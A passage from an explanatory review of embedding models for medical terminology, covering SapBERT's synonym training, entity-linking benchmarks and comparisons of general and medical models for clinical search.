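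Take "hydroxychloroquine" as the anchor, "Plaquenil" as the match and "chloroquine", a different malaria drug, as the non-match. Suppose the similarity is 0.4 for the match and 0.8 for the non-match. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × similarity), which gives 1.10 for the match and 0.63 for the non-match. Since 1.10 is more than 0.63 + 0.2, the triplet is hard and stays in. Its contribution to the loss, before the division by B, is

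½ log(1 + exp(2 × 0.3)) + (1/50) log(1 + exp(50 × 0.1)) = 0.52 + 0.10 = 0.62

If training reverses the two similarities, the non-match part falls to 0.30 and the match part to almost zero. By then the triplet no longer counts as hard, so training drops it and continues with other names.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model without selecting hard triplets, accuracy on a test of patients' forum posts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, because easy examples far outnumbered the useful ones.

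One weakness is that the software looks for hard non-matches only among the 512 names in each batch. If the batches are random, even two concepts with 50 pairs each have only about a 5% chance of appearing in the same batch during the single pass through the data. The training may therefore never compare "hypertension" with "hypotension", although it compares each of them with many less similar names.

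### Large gains on research articles, smaller ones elsewhere

Liu and colleagues applied the method to seven BERT models and tested them on six datasets without training on those datasets. The table gives the results for PubMedBERT, a BERT model trained on biomedical articles, which did best overall after the synonym training.

| Dataset | Source of the terms | Concepts to choose from | Right concept first, before | Right concept first, after | Right concept in top five, after |
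|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI disease | Diseases in research abstracts | 11,915 | 77.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| BC5CDR diseases | Diseases in research articles | 11,915 | 89.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| BC5CDR chemicals | Chemicals in research articles | 171,203 | 93.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| MedMentions | Concepts of many kinds in research abstracts | 3,415,665 | 43.9% | 50.8% | 74.4% |
| AskAPatient | Patients' posts about drug side effects | 1,036 | 42.5% | 70.5% | 88.9% |
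| COMETA | Health discussions on Reddit | 350,830 | 46.8% | 65.9% | 77.9% |

Accuracy is above 90% for the names of diseases and chemicals in research articles, but only 50.8% on MedMentions and 65.9% on COMETA. The number of concepts to choose from explains part of the gap, since MedMentions has nearly 300 times as many as the disease sets. It can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy is only 70.5% on AskAPatient, which has the shortest concept list of the six datasets, but 96.5% on the chemicals set, whose list is 165 times as long.

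The wording of the terms seems to matter more. Researchers mostly write names that are already in a terminology, or something close to them, while patients write phrases such as "scratchy throat". When Liu and colleagues trained SapBERT further on examples from each dataset, its accuracy rose to 89.0% on AskAPatient and 75.1% on COMETA, but it barely changed on research articles and in some cases fell. The UMLS had already supplied most of what the model needed for research articles, but the model had to learn patients' wording from examples that patients had written.

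On MedMentions, the right concept is in the top five for 74.4% of terms but first for only 50.8%. For about a quarter of the terms, then, the embedding places the right concept close to the term but places another concept closer.

The starting model made little difference for research articles. Ordinary BERT, with no medical training, scored 67.6% on the NCBI set before the synonym training and 91.6% after it, almost level with PubMedBERT. On COMETA, BERT was still 6 points behind PubMedBERT, at 59.5%.

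A test closer in design to the 2020 one gave a less favourable result. *Evaluating Biomedical BERT Models for Vocabulary Alignment at Scale in the UMLS* (Bajaj, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models could decide whether two UMLS terms are synonyms. The test set had 5.6 million synonym pairs and 167 million other pairs, some chosen for their similar wording, such as "lung disease and disorder" and "head disease and disorder". None of the nine BERT models tested, including SapBERT, beat an earlier network built on fastText embeddings.

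That comparison put SapBERT at a disadvantage. The rival network had trained on 22 million of the synonym pairs. Bajaj and colleagues either used the BERT models without tuning them for the task or fed their embeddings into the same network one token at a time, whereas SapBERT is trained to produce one embedding for a whole term. Still, the result is a warning that a model that scores well at linking terms to codes may not do as well at judging whether two terms are synonyms.

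### CODER and BioLORD

Two models from 2022 use more of the UMLS than its synonyms. CODER, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, also trains on relationships between concepts and covers several languages. BioLORD trains the embedding of a concept's name to be closer to that of its definition, or of a short description assembled from the concept's relationships. The assembled descriptions are necessary because few concepts have a definition. *Improving medical term embeddings using UMLS Metathesaurus* counted 188,050 concepts with definitions, out of more than 2.5 million.

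*SynCABEL* (Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues, 2026) compared CODER with two versions of SapBERT on a subset of MedMentions. The original SapBERT ranked the right concept first for 51.1% of terms, CODER for 56.6% and a later multilingual SapBERT for 64.6%. These results suggest that CODER's additions help, but less than the choice of model and languages.

SapBERT is still used, often combined with spelling comparisons. *Hybrid Re-ranking for Biomedical Entity Linking using SapBERT Embeddings* (Peña Gnecco, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) combined SapBERT's cosine similarities with edit distance and a measure of overlap. This method ranked the correct UMLS concept first for 71.8% of terms in the development data of a 2025 competition.

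### Embeddings for the shortlist, a language model for the choice

SapBERT alone matches a term to the name with the nearest embedding, even if another name is almost as near. Newer systems use embeddings only to shortlist candidates, then use a language model, which can take definitions into account, to make the final choice. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the Human Phenotype Ontology, a terminology of 19,836 concepts that describe patients' signs and symptoms.

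One method leaves a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model unchanged and trains a single matrix on top of it. The matrix is a grid of numbers that converts each embedding into a new one, so that names of the same concept move closer together. For each name, the non-matches used in training are the ten most similar other concepts in the whole terminology. Unlike SapBERT's non-matches, they don't depend on what is in the batch.

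For each phrase, the system retrieves the 20 nearest concepts and passes them, with their synonyms and definitions, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranks all 20. If the concept it ranks first is not the concept with the nearest embedding, and the leading candidates are closely related in the terminology, the system prompts it to rank them again with those relationships stated.

Song and colleagues tested this on 13,390 phrases from seven datasets. The unmodified embeddings ranked the right concept first for 80.8% of the phrases, and the trained matrix raised that to 82.6%. Adding the language model raised it to 86.65%, and the final check of relationships raised it to 86.75%. The check corrected very few phrases. For one of them, "lack of sleep features", it replaced the language model's choice, "sleep disturbance", with the more specific "insomnia".

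The system's accuracy fell as phrases shared fewer words with the concept's listed names, from 99.9% when a phrase had exactly the same words as one of the names to 84.1% when the overlap was high, 74.6% when it was low and 58.1% when there was none. The system also did worse on longer phrases, getting 91.9% of one-word phrases right but only 73.2% of those with four or more words. Synonyms with no shared words, the main difficulty in the 2020 test, are still the hardest cases for a 2026 system with a strong language model.

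OntologyAligner reached 92.2% on the NCBI disease set, practically the same as SapBERT's 92.0% six years earlier, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. BioSyn, an older linking system, scores 91.1% on that set in Liu and colleagues' table and 79.9% in Song and colleagues', who took the figure from a separate benchmark. The scoring rules or the versions of the terminology must differ considerably, so a difference of a few points between two papers means little.

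### Why the shortlist sets a ceiling

A language model that must choose from a shortlist can't recover a concept that is not on it. Suppose the right concept is on the shortlist for 90% of terms, and the language model picks it in 95% of those cases. The system is then right for

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5% of terms.

A perfect picker would raise that to only 90%, because the shortlist lacks the right concept for one term in ten. If the developers kept the same picker but improved the embeddings until 98% of shortlists held the right concept, the result would be 93.1%.

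On MedMentions, SapBERT ranked the right concept among its top five candidates for 74.4% of terms. A system choosing only from those five candidates would therefore be wrong for about a quarter of terms, even if it picked the right concept whenever it was listed.

A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right concept, but it does not necessarily improve accuracy. On a sample of 2,100 phrases, Song and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 83.5% with one candidate to about 87.5% with three, then stayed between 87.5% and 88.0% with up to 20. Either the right concept seldom appeared beyond the third candidate, or the language model seldom chose it when it did.

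On the same sample, changing the embedding model affected accuracy more than changing the language model. Accuracy ranged from 87.2% to 88.6% across four language models, and from 81.6% to 87.7% across six embedding models. The BERT models without synonym training scored lowest. BioLORD scored 87.1%, about the same as the much newer OpenAI embeddings. A better language model will therefore do little for a system with weak embeddings.

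Shortlists can be much worse than in these tests when the names come from ordinary records. In *Lettuce*, Mitchell-White, Omidvar and colleagues (2026) matched local drug names to a standard vocabulary for research. For 218 drugs from trials at Nottingham University Hospitals, the best embeddings put the right concept in the top ten 79.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for keyword search. For names reported by participants in a Singapore health study, which included brand names and misspellings, the figures were 22.3% and 10.3%.

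Lettuce can exceed its shortlist's coverage because it lets the language model answer outside the list. The shortlist serves as a hint, and the software looks up whatever name the model gives. The best combination was right for 89.9% of the Nottingham drugs, 10 points above the best shortlist's coverage. For the Singapore names it reached 45.5%, using a keyword shortlist that contained the right answer only 10.3% of the time. Much of the knowledge must have come from the language model itself, although the same model scored only 35% without a shortlist. However, the model can give a name that is not in the vocabulary, and the software must then search for the nearest one that is.

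### Writing the concept's name directly

SynCABEL, which Remaki and colleagues released in January 2026, does not use a shortlist but still prevents invented names. They trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to read a term in its sentence and write the name of the concept. At each step, the software allows only tokens that continue a name in the terminology. After "A", for instance, the model can spell "Aortic" or "Atherosclerosis" but not a name outside the terminology.

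This approach needs labelled examples, and experts have labelled only a small share of medical concepts. Remaki and colleagues therefore had a larger Llama model write three example sentences for each concept, such as one about a young athlete with apophysitis (inflammation where a tendon joins a growing bone). They mixed these with the expert-labelled examples in equal proportions. For the English and French tests, they generated sentences only for concepts that have a definition, which make up at most 6.5% of the terminology.

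The table shows how often the model gave exactly the right concept.

| Test | Human examples only | With written examples |
|---|---|---|
| MedMentions subset (English abstracts) | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| QUAERO-MEDLINE (French article titles) | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| QUAERO-EMEA (French drug documents) | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| SPACCC (Spanish clinical cases) | 64.2% | 67.0% |

All the systems in this comparison except a rule-based one received the correct broad category for each term, such as "disorders", which makes the task easier than it would be in a hospital. Embeddings also remain competitive when they include the surrounding sentence. ArboEL, a 2022 system that compares such embeddings, scored 74.5% on the MedMentions subset, within a point of SynCABEL, but was well behind it on the French and Spanish tests.

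Concepts without human examples are still the main weakness. In the Spanish cases, the model was right for 83.0% of terms whose concept appeared in the human training data and 30.2% of the rest. Without the written examples, accuracy on the rest was 20.8%.

An answer can miss the exact code and still be close. Remaki and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the mismatches in the Spanish cases. Exact matches and the mismatches it judged clinically correct made up 72.6% of all answers. It judged another 11.0% too broad, 5.9% too narrow and 10.5% unrelated to the right concept. These shares are rough, because GPT-5.2 agreed with a clinician on only 66.2% of the 150 mismatches both judged. When they disagreed, it was more often too strict than too lenient. Whether a code is too broad also depends on its use. A code for diabetes in general may be good enough to find patients for a study but not to record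 which type a patient has.

Remaki and colleagues discarded the model's uncertain answers, keeping only those with a confidence score above 0.9. Of the remaining answers, 80.8% were correct, but the system then found only 61.9% of the concepts in the Spanish cases.

### A contest on hospital notes

Most of these tests use research articles or terms that someone has already picked out of the text. In 2023 and 2024, SNOMED International held a contest in which software had to both find the terms in real hospital notes and link them to codes. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds marked 74,808 terms in 272 discharge notes from a Boston hospital and linked them to 6,624 SNOMED CT concepts. Entrants trained their systems on 204 of the notes, and the organisers tested them on the other 68.

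The score for each concept is the number of characters that both the software and the annotators assigned to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. If the annotators marked "CT head" and the software marked only "CT", they agree on two of seven characters, which gives 0.29. The final score is the average over all concepts, so a concept that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 200 times.

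| Team | Method | Final score | Concepts in the training notes | Concepts only in the test notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Dictionary | 0.420 | 0.526 | 0.270 |
| SNOBERT | Two BERT models | 0.419 | 0.521 | 0.235 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | Language models choosing among retrieved concepts | 0.378 | 0.470 | 0.231 |

The winner made its links without embeddings, using a dictionary built from the training notes and expanded with outside resources. Its lead over the BERT system was not statistically significant. Davidson and colleagues treated the annotators' agreement with each other, about 0.85 on a similar measure, as the highest score a system could reach. They judged none of the entries usable for clinical decision support.

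For 1,260 concepts, all three systems scored below 0.1. In about half of these failures the software missed the term, and in the rest it found the term but linked it to another concept. Davidson and colleagues give the example of "symptom not changed", which occurs 20 times in the notes, usually as "stable". But "stable" and a few similar phrases usually refer to "patient's condition stable", which occurs 206 times. All three systems linked them to the common concept and scored zero on the rare one. A person might also struggle to tell the two concepts apart, since they mean nearly the same thing.

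Having few examples was the best predictor of failure. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (Noori, 2026) found that 52% of the concepts in the training notes appear in only one note, and that 31% of the concepts in the test notes never appear in the training notes. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the shortage of data limited the systems more than their design did.

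The contest ended in March 2024, before the language models that Song and colleagues used came out, so its scores probably understate what current systems can do. In *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge*, Hardman, Banks and colleagues (2026) announced an ongoing version that opened in March 2026, with about 5,000 new annotations that entrants can't see.

### Word embeddings in a working tool

MedCAT, a tool that finds and labels concepts in medical records, still uses concept embeddings built from word2vec, an older method. It looks terms up in a dictionary, and when a name belongs to several concepts, it compares the embeddings of the surrounding words with a stored embedding for each concept. MedCAT's developers found that fastText, GloVe and BERT embeddings did no better than word2vec at this task.

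The stored embeddings cover few concepts, because a concept must occur in the training text to get one. Pytlak, Fajdek and colleagues trained MedCAT on a large collection of biomedical articles in *Bag of Concepts Can Enhance Other Text Representations for Medical Systematic Review* (2026), and obtained embeddings for 318,830 of 2.7 million UMLS concepts, or 11.8%. For the rest, MedCAT has no embedding to compare with the context. Their version scored an F1 of 0.442 on MedMentions. F1 combines the share of the software's labels that are right with the share of the annotators' labels that the software finds, and a perfect score is 1. The score is lower than those in the earlier tables partly because MedCAT has to find the terms as well as link them.

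### What synonym lists cannot supply

A synonym list lacks names that came into use after its release. SapBERT was trained on the 2020 UMLS, so it can compute an embedding for a newer drug name from the name's fragments, but its training did not link that name to the right concept. Definitions can help with new names. The method in *Improving medical term embeddings using UMLS Metathesaurus* combines the embedding learned from a term's neighbouring words with the average embedding of the words in its definition. It gives the definition more weight for rarer terms and relies on it entirely for terms that never occur in the training text. However, the newest names are the least likely to have a written definition.

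Sometimes the terminology has no suitable concept. Of the 250 Nottingham drugs that Mitchell-White and colleagues began with, 32 had no counterpart in the standard vocabulary. In a widely used set of intensive-care notes, about 30% of the marked disorders have no concept number, according to *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* (2026). Both projects removed these cases before testing, as is common, but a working system has to handle them. Because a nearest-neighbour search always returns some concept, the system needs a similarity cut-off below which it gives no answer.

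International lists also miss local shorthand, such as one hospital's use of "stable" to mean that a symptom has not changed. The winning dictionary in the SNOMED CT contest did well partly because it took such wording from the hospital's notes. All the notes came from that one hospital, so it is unknown how well the dictionary would work at another.

A synonym list also cannot show which meaning of an ambiguous abbreviation is intended. For example, "AS" can mean aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or ankylosing spondylitis (a form of arthritis). SapBERT receives the term without its sentence, so it gives "AS" the same embedding in a cardiology note and a rheumatology note. It also converts all text to lower case, which makes the abbreviation identical to the word "as".

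With simple methods, the text around a term is often not enough to identify its concept. Noori hid the term itself and tried to recover the concept from about 350 characters on either side. The best method, which weighted the words in the context by how distinctive they are, ranked the right concept in its top ten in 33.4% of cases. For concepts that occurred in only one or two training notes, the figure was 7.7%. This task is harder than choosing between two meanings of "AS", and Noori tested no modern language model, so these figures probably understate how much context can help.

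Finally, the lists contain errors that training carries into the embeddings. Bajaj and colleagues, who included staff of the library that publishes the UMLS, call the work of sorting its names into concepts "expensive and error-prone". Training on a wrong synonym pulls the embeddings of two different concepts together. If the UMLS mistakenly lists one disease under two concept numbers, SapBERT's training treats the two names as a non-match and pushes their embeddings apart. The search for hard triplets is more likely to select these names if their embeddings start close together.

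The test data also contain errors. Hardman and colleagues report that a review of the SNOMED CT contest notes affected about 4.5% of the annotations by changing concepts, adjusting boundaries, and deleting or adding annotations. On test sets where the best systems score above 90%, that many errors could hide real differences between them.

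## General-purpose and medical embedding models compared

General-purpose models sometimes came close to medical ones in the results from rated pairs and synonym training. This gives some reason to doubt that training on medical text helps, which developers of medical language models usually assume. BioBERT, for example, was trained on biomedical articles, and ClinicalBERT on hospital records. A model whose training text cont
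ains "cerebrovascular accident" thousands of times seems likely to represent the term better than a model trained on web pages.

### A thousand reworded diagnoses

Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search*, compared how well 19 free models matched reworded descriptions of ICD-10-CM codes to the originals. They drew 100 codes at random, half of them three-character categories such as I50 (heart failure) and half more specific six-character codes. ChatGPT reworded each description ten times. Each model computed embeddings for the official descriptions and the 1,000 rewordings, and a match counted as correct if the official description nearest to a rewording was the one it came from.

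The table shows nine of the 19 models.

| Model | Training text | Trained to compare whole texts | Exact code | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v2 | General | Yes | 84.0% | 92.8% |
| e5-small-v2 | General | Yes | 82.6% | 92.1% |
| S-PubMedBERT | Medical, then general | Yes | 78.1% | 91.8% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | General | Yes | 74.6% | 92.5% |
| ClinicalBERT | Medical | No | 64.4% | 82.6% |
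| BERT | General | No | 52.1% | 76.4% |
| BioBERT | Medical | No | 50.5% | 78.8% |
| PubMedBERT | Medical | No | 48.9% | 76.0% |
| BERT, larger version | General | No | 31.5% | 65.1% |

The best general model beat the best medical one by almost 20 percentage points, and Excoffier and colleagues conclude that general models are better at this task. But the scores divide more cleanly by training method. Six of the 19 models were trained to compare whole texts, and they had the six highest scores, from 74.6% to 84.0%. The other 13, including all nine purely medical models, scored between 31.5% and 64.4%.

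Within that weaker group, the medical models did slightly better, averaging 48.9% against 42.1% for the four general ones. Closely related general and medical models scored nearly the same. Longformer, a general model for long texts, scored 48.6%, and its clinical counterpart scored 46.9%.

Excoffier and colleagues recognise that the training method matters, but they also suggest that medical models have seen too little everyday language. Their results can't show whether this is true, because they tested no purely medical model trained on whole texts. The closest was S-PubMedBERT, which is PubMedBERT further trained on general web searches and the passages that answer them. That training raised its score by 29 points, to within six points of the best general model.

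### "Pregnancy in the wrong place" and "Heart collapse"

Many of the rewordings are easy. Code S48 is "traumatic amputation of shoulder and upper arm", and its ten rewordings include "traumatic amputation of the shoulder and upper arm" and "upper arm and shoulder traumatic amputation". All ten keep the words "shoulder" and "upper arm", and only three replace "amputation" with another word. A program that counted shared words would probably do well here, but Excoffier and colleagues did not test one. The 84.0% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model recognises synonyms with no words in common.

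A few rewordings are much harder, and the three best general models and the three best medical ones all chose the wrong code for 91 of them. In one, ChatGPT turned "ectopic pregnancy", in which the embryo implants outside the womb, into "pregnancy in the wrong place". One general model chose the code for problems related to unwanted pregnancy. A medical model chose the code for a foreign body in the bladder, which also involves something in the wrong place. Only the word "pregnancy" helps to find the right code, so a model has to connect a lay description with a technical term.

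For "heart collapse", a rewording of "heart failure", the three general models returned the code for a collapsed lung, apparently matching "collapse", while the three medical models found heart failure. All three medical models were right and all three general ones wrong for only two of the 1,000 rewordings, whereas the reverse was true for 87. One of the 87 was "heart deterioration", which ClinicalBERT matched to the toxic effect of detergents, perhaps because "deterioration" and "detergents" begin with the same five letters.

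A doctor might also reject "heart collapse" as a name for heart failure because it could mean cardiac arrest. Excoffier and colleagues argue that poor rewordings are rare and put every model at the same disadvantage. This argument supports the comparison between models more than the accuracy of each score.

### Finding one document among 500

Clinical search usually involves whole documents. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) used these instead of short descriptions to compare keyword search with ten embedding models, two of which were also tested in a second configuration. The keyword method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The study used three collections of 500 documents: dictated notes from 40 specialties, case reports from medical journals, and synthetic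 notes written by a language model.

Each query had one right answer, the document it came from. Keyword queries were lists of three to six terms, such as "Cardiology Dyspnea Hypertension HbA1c". Sentence queries were usually the first one or two sentences of the document.

Mikkelsen scored the results by mean reciprocal rank. A query earns 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, with nothing for documents below tenth place. The final score is the average over all queries. If three queries put the right document in first, fourth and twelfth place, the score is

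(1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 0.42

A score of 0.5 can mean that the right document always ranks second, or that it ranks first for half the queries and never appears for the rest.

These are the scores for keyword queries, with each document represented by a single embedding:

| Method | Dictated notes | Case reports | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic (general) | 0.768 | 0.460 | 0.288 |
| BGE (general) | 0.759 | 0.459 | 0.253 |
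| Keyword search | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.266 |
| MedCPT (medical, trained for search) | 0.624 | 0.569 | 0.212 |
| BioLORD-2023 (medical, trained on names and definitions) | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
| BioBERT | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.014 |

General models did best on the dictated notes, but keyword search was far ahead on the case reports. The best embedding model on the case reports was MedCPT, a medical model trained on PubMed searches and the articles that matched them. ClinicalBERT was the best purely medical model on reworded diagnoses but came near the bottom on all three collections, so a good result on short phrases evidently does not carry over to documents.

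### How much depends on the model

Mikkelsen also tried four ways of dividing documents into passages, which gave 288 combinations of model, collection, query format and division method. He then calculated how much of the variance in the scores each factor explained. The model explained 40.8%, the document collection 24.6%, the query format 19.2% and the division method only 0.2%. Most of the rest came from combinations of factors, such as a model doing unusually well on one collection.

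These shares depend on which models are compared. Mikkelsen included several that hardly work for search, which increases the model's share. The choice of model would matter less to a hospital choosing among four good ones. The shares also describe averages over hundreds of queries. In an analysis of individual queries, model, collection and query format together explained only 37.3% of the variance, because some queries are harder than others.

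The ranking of the models also changed between collections. Mikkelsen measured this with Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings. With keyword queries, tau between the rankings on dictated notes and case reports was 0.59. With sentence queries, tau was between 0.82 and 0.87 for every pair of collections.

Query format can greatly affect a model's score. On case reports, BioLORD scored 0.225 with keywords and 0.884 with sentences, while BGE scored 0.459 and 0.883. A team that tested only keywords would have rejected BioLORD, even though it performed about as well as BGE on sentences.

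But the sentence queries for the case reports were opening lines copied from the documents, and few doctors search for a record that way. Copied text also favours keyword search, which scored 0.999 on these queries. The keyword queries were flawed too, because the program that produced them picked out capitalised terms, some of which were standard headings that appear in many notes.

To check the rankings, Mikkelsen had GPT-4o extract the specialty, diagnoses and other basic facts from 100 documents per collection, then write new queries from those facts alone. The new rankings resembled the old ones, with a tau between 0.59 and 0.90. Keyword search still scored 0.980 on case reports with sentence queries, so copied wording explains little of its success there. On the synthetic notes, keyword search's score for keyword queries rose from 0.266 to 0.856 because the new keywords were cleaner.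 The average score over all methods rose from 0.458 to 0.701. Cleaner queries probably explain much of that rise, though using 100 documents instead of 500 may have contributed. Some of a document's wording could still reach the query, because GPT-4o had read the document to extract the facts.

### When all embeddings point the same way

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT each produce embeddings that all point in nearly the same direction, which helps to explain their low scores. Mikkelsen measured this property, called anisotropy, as the average cosine similarity of 1,000 random pairs of embeddings. For the dictated notes, the average was 0.95 for BioBERT (an angle of about 18 degrees), 0.91 for ClinicalBERT (about 25 degrees) and 0.25 for BioLORD (about 76 degrees).

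If two unrelated notes already have a similarity of 0.95, little room remains for a related pair to score higher. Suppose three notes have the embeddings a = (10, 1, 0), b = (10, 0, 1) and c = (10, 2, 0). The first number is the same for every note and carries no information. The other two describe the content, in which a resembles c and has nothing in common with b. The similarities are

- a and c: 102 / √(101 × 104) = 0.995
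- a and b: 100 / 101 = 0.990

The related pair still scores higher, but only by 0.005, and a small effect from a note's length or layout could reverse the order. Without the first number, the similarities would be 1 and 0.

An anisotropic model can still search well if the remaining differences between its similarity scores follow meaning. BGE's random pairs had an average similarity of 0.67, much higher than BioLORD's, yet BGE found the right dictated note more often.

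Mikkelsen's follow-up, *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026), found an average similarity of 0.93 for ordinary BERT, about the same as for ClinicalBERT, so medical text is not the cause of the defect either. Mikkelsen also tried to correct the defect without retraining by whitening the embeddings, which means subtracting their average and rescaling the result so that no direction dominates. Whitening raised BioBERT's score from 0.396 to 0.592 and ClinicalBERT's from 0.229 to 0.436, so these models had captured some useful distinctions that the shared direction was hiding.

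Whitening slightly worsened the models that were already good at search, lowering BGE's score from 0.872 to 0.826. The results also depended heavily on one technical setting, because Mikkelsen fitted the whitening to only 80 documents at a time. Even after whitening, BioBERT still scored well below the models trained for search.

### Separating the training method from the medical text

The follow-up also compared models that differ mainly in one respect. It used 100 documents from each collection and queries that GPT-4o wrote from extracted facts, so its scores cannot be compared with those in the earlier table.

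| | Not trained to compare texts | Trained to compare texts |
|---|---|---|
| General text | BERT: 0.250 | BGE: 0.872 |
| Medical text | BioBERT: 0.398 | MedCPT: 0.816; BioLORD-2023: 0.798 |

Models trained to compare texts scored 0.40 to 0.62 higher than models without that training. Among the models without it, those trained on medical text scored 0.15 higher than general-purpose ones, but this gain is inconsistent, because ClinicalBERT scored 0.230, below ordinary BERT. Among the models trained to compare texts, those also trained on medical text scored 0.06 to 0.07 lower.

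The comparison is not perfectly controlled. BGE and BERT have the same architecture, but BioLORD started from a different general model, and the developers used different amounts and kinds of training data. Mikkelsen therefore calls the training method the stronger explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. Excoffier and colleagues' results support this explanation, since further training on general text raised the score of the medical model PubMedBERT by 29 points, producing S-PubMedBERT.

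The training must also suit the task. *The Specialist's Paradox* (2025) describes a test in which six models sorted 70 medical subject headings into seven specialties, such as cardiology and dentistry. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. MPNet, a general model trained on sentence pairs, scored 0.84. A version of BioBERT trained to judge whether sentences agree in meaning scored 0.81, but S-PubMedBERT scored 0.51.

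The paper attributes S-PubMedBERT's poor result to training on medical text alone. However, the model was also trained to match questions with passages, which does not teach it to group short terms by specialty. The test is too limited to rank models, because it used only 70 terms and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions before grouping them. It does suggest that a model can do well at one kind of comparison and poorly at another.

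### Real hospital records and the choice of pooling

None of Mikkelsen's documents came directly from a hospital's record system. Myers, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned on Information Retrieval in Electronic Health Records*, used notes from the University of Wisconsin hospital and from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. They split the notes into passages of up to 256 tokens and tested how well seven models could find the passages that mentioned a patient's main diagnosis, antibiotics or procedures. They scored the models by mean average precision, which approaches 1 as the relevant passages move to the top of each model's results.

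BGE, the smallest model at 335 million parameters, scored highest on both collections, with 0.403 on the Wisconsin collection and 0.475 on MIMIC-III. GatorTron, a clinical model with 8.9 billion parameters, scored 0.191 and 0.270, although its training text included part of MIMIC-III. It did worse than a random order on one of the six tests. BioMistral, a version of the language model Mistral further trained on biomedical articles, did not differ significantly from Mistral.

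As in the 2024 comparison of reworded diagnoses, neither medical model was trained to compare texts, so BGE's lead does not show that training on general text is better. Myers and colleagues also used an embedding model, BioLORD, to build part of the answer key. They counted a mention of a diagnosis or procedure as relevant if its BioLORD embedding was similar enough to that of the known answer. This let them recognise "left knee OA" as osteoarthritis of the left knee, but it could also have introduced BioLORD's errors into the key.

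The choice of pooling method affected most models. For nearly all of these, averaging over all tokens, sometimes with weights, was among the best methods. Pooling mattered more for passages than for queries. Small changes in a query's wording could matter as much as either. With Llama 3, changing "primary diagnosis" to "patient's primary diagnosis" raised the score from 0.27 to 0.37.

These results cast doubt on one of Mikkelsen's. E5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model, scored only 0.062 on his dictated notes when he used the last token's vector as the embedding (last-token pooling), as its developers recommend. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens raised the score to 0.344. Mikkelsen suggests that last-token pooling does not suit clinical text, but it was among the best options when Myers and colleagues tested a further-trained version of E5-Mistral on real clinical notes.

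Other developers have also had good results with last-token pooling. Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, found it slightly better than averaging in early trials, and their best medical search model uses it with Mistral. Mikkelsen's set-up may therefore have been faulty, for example by reading the numbers at the wrong position. The follow-up does not settle this, because it changed the pooling and removed the model's instruction at the same time. The low score is weak evidence against E5-Mistral, or against large embedding models in general.

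### Where medical training data helps

A fairer way to test medical data is to take a model that already compares texts well and train it further on pairs of medical texts. Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025) did this with GTE, a general embedding model, in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*. They used about 2 million pairs, such as a research article's title with the first sentence of its abstract, or a patient's main complaint with the history of the illness. They named the result MedTE and tested it on 51 tasks, including classifying texts, grouping them, matching pairs and searching.

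MedTE averaged 0.578 and GTE 0.529, while ClinicalBERT scored 0.366 and ordinary BERT 0.362. MedTE and GTE have the same architecture and starting point, so the difference of about 0.05 between them is good evidence that training on pairs of medical texts can help. Both models outscored ClinicalBERT and BERT, which were not trained to compare texts, by a much larger margin of at least 0.16.

The main reservation about MedTE's results is that the same team built the model and the benchmark, largely from the same sources. Khodadad and colleagues removed the test texts from the training data but still trained MedTE on the same kinds of document. Its average rose from 0.53 to 0.61 on hospital notes and from 0.72 to 0.81 on descriptions of clinical trials. It fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on PubMed abstracts, and also fell on two collections of preprints. An unrelated medical model, MedEmbed, also beat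 GTE, but only by 0.01.

Tests from 2026 also found modest gains from medical data. Khattab and colleagues compared search models on seven public medical datasets, scoring each model from 0 to 1 by how near the top of its results the relevant texts appeared. E5 Large, a general model from 2022 with 335 million parameters, scored 0.654. BMRetriever, a medical model with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.645, and Promptriever, a general model with 7 billion, scored 0.682.

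Khattab and colleagues got their best results by training separate copies of a model on medical and general examples, then merging the copies by combining their parameters. The medical examples included difficult non-matches written by GPT-5 that shared words with the query but did not answer it. The largest merged model scored 0.693. These datasets consist mainly of research articles and health questions, so the scores may not hold for patient records.

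Training for one task and one language can make a much larger difference. Rey-Blanco and Cruz (2026), in *Small data but Specific*, built a system that assigns Spanish ICD-10 codes. A language model wrote about 19,500 training examples, with non-matches from the same chapter of the code list. A second model reordered the shortlist by reading the query and each candidate together. On 3,664 phrases from Spanish case reports, the system ranked the right code first 70.9% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the best public general model and 19.3% for a biomedical model trained on English.

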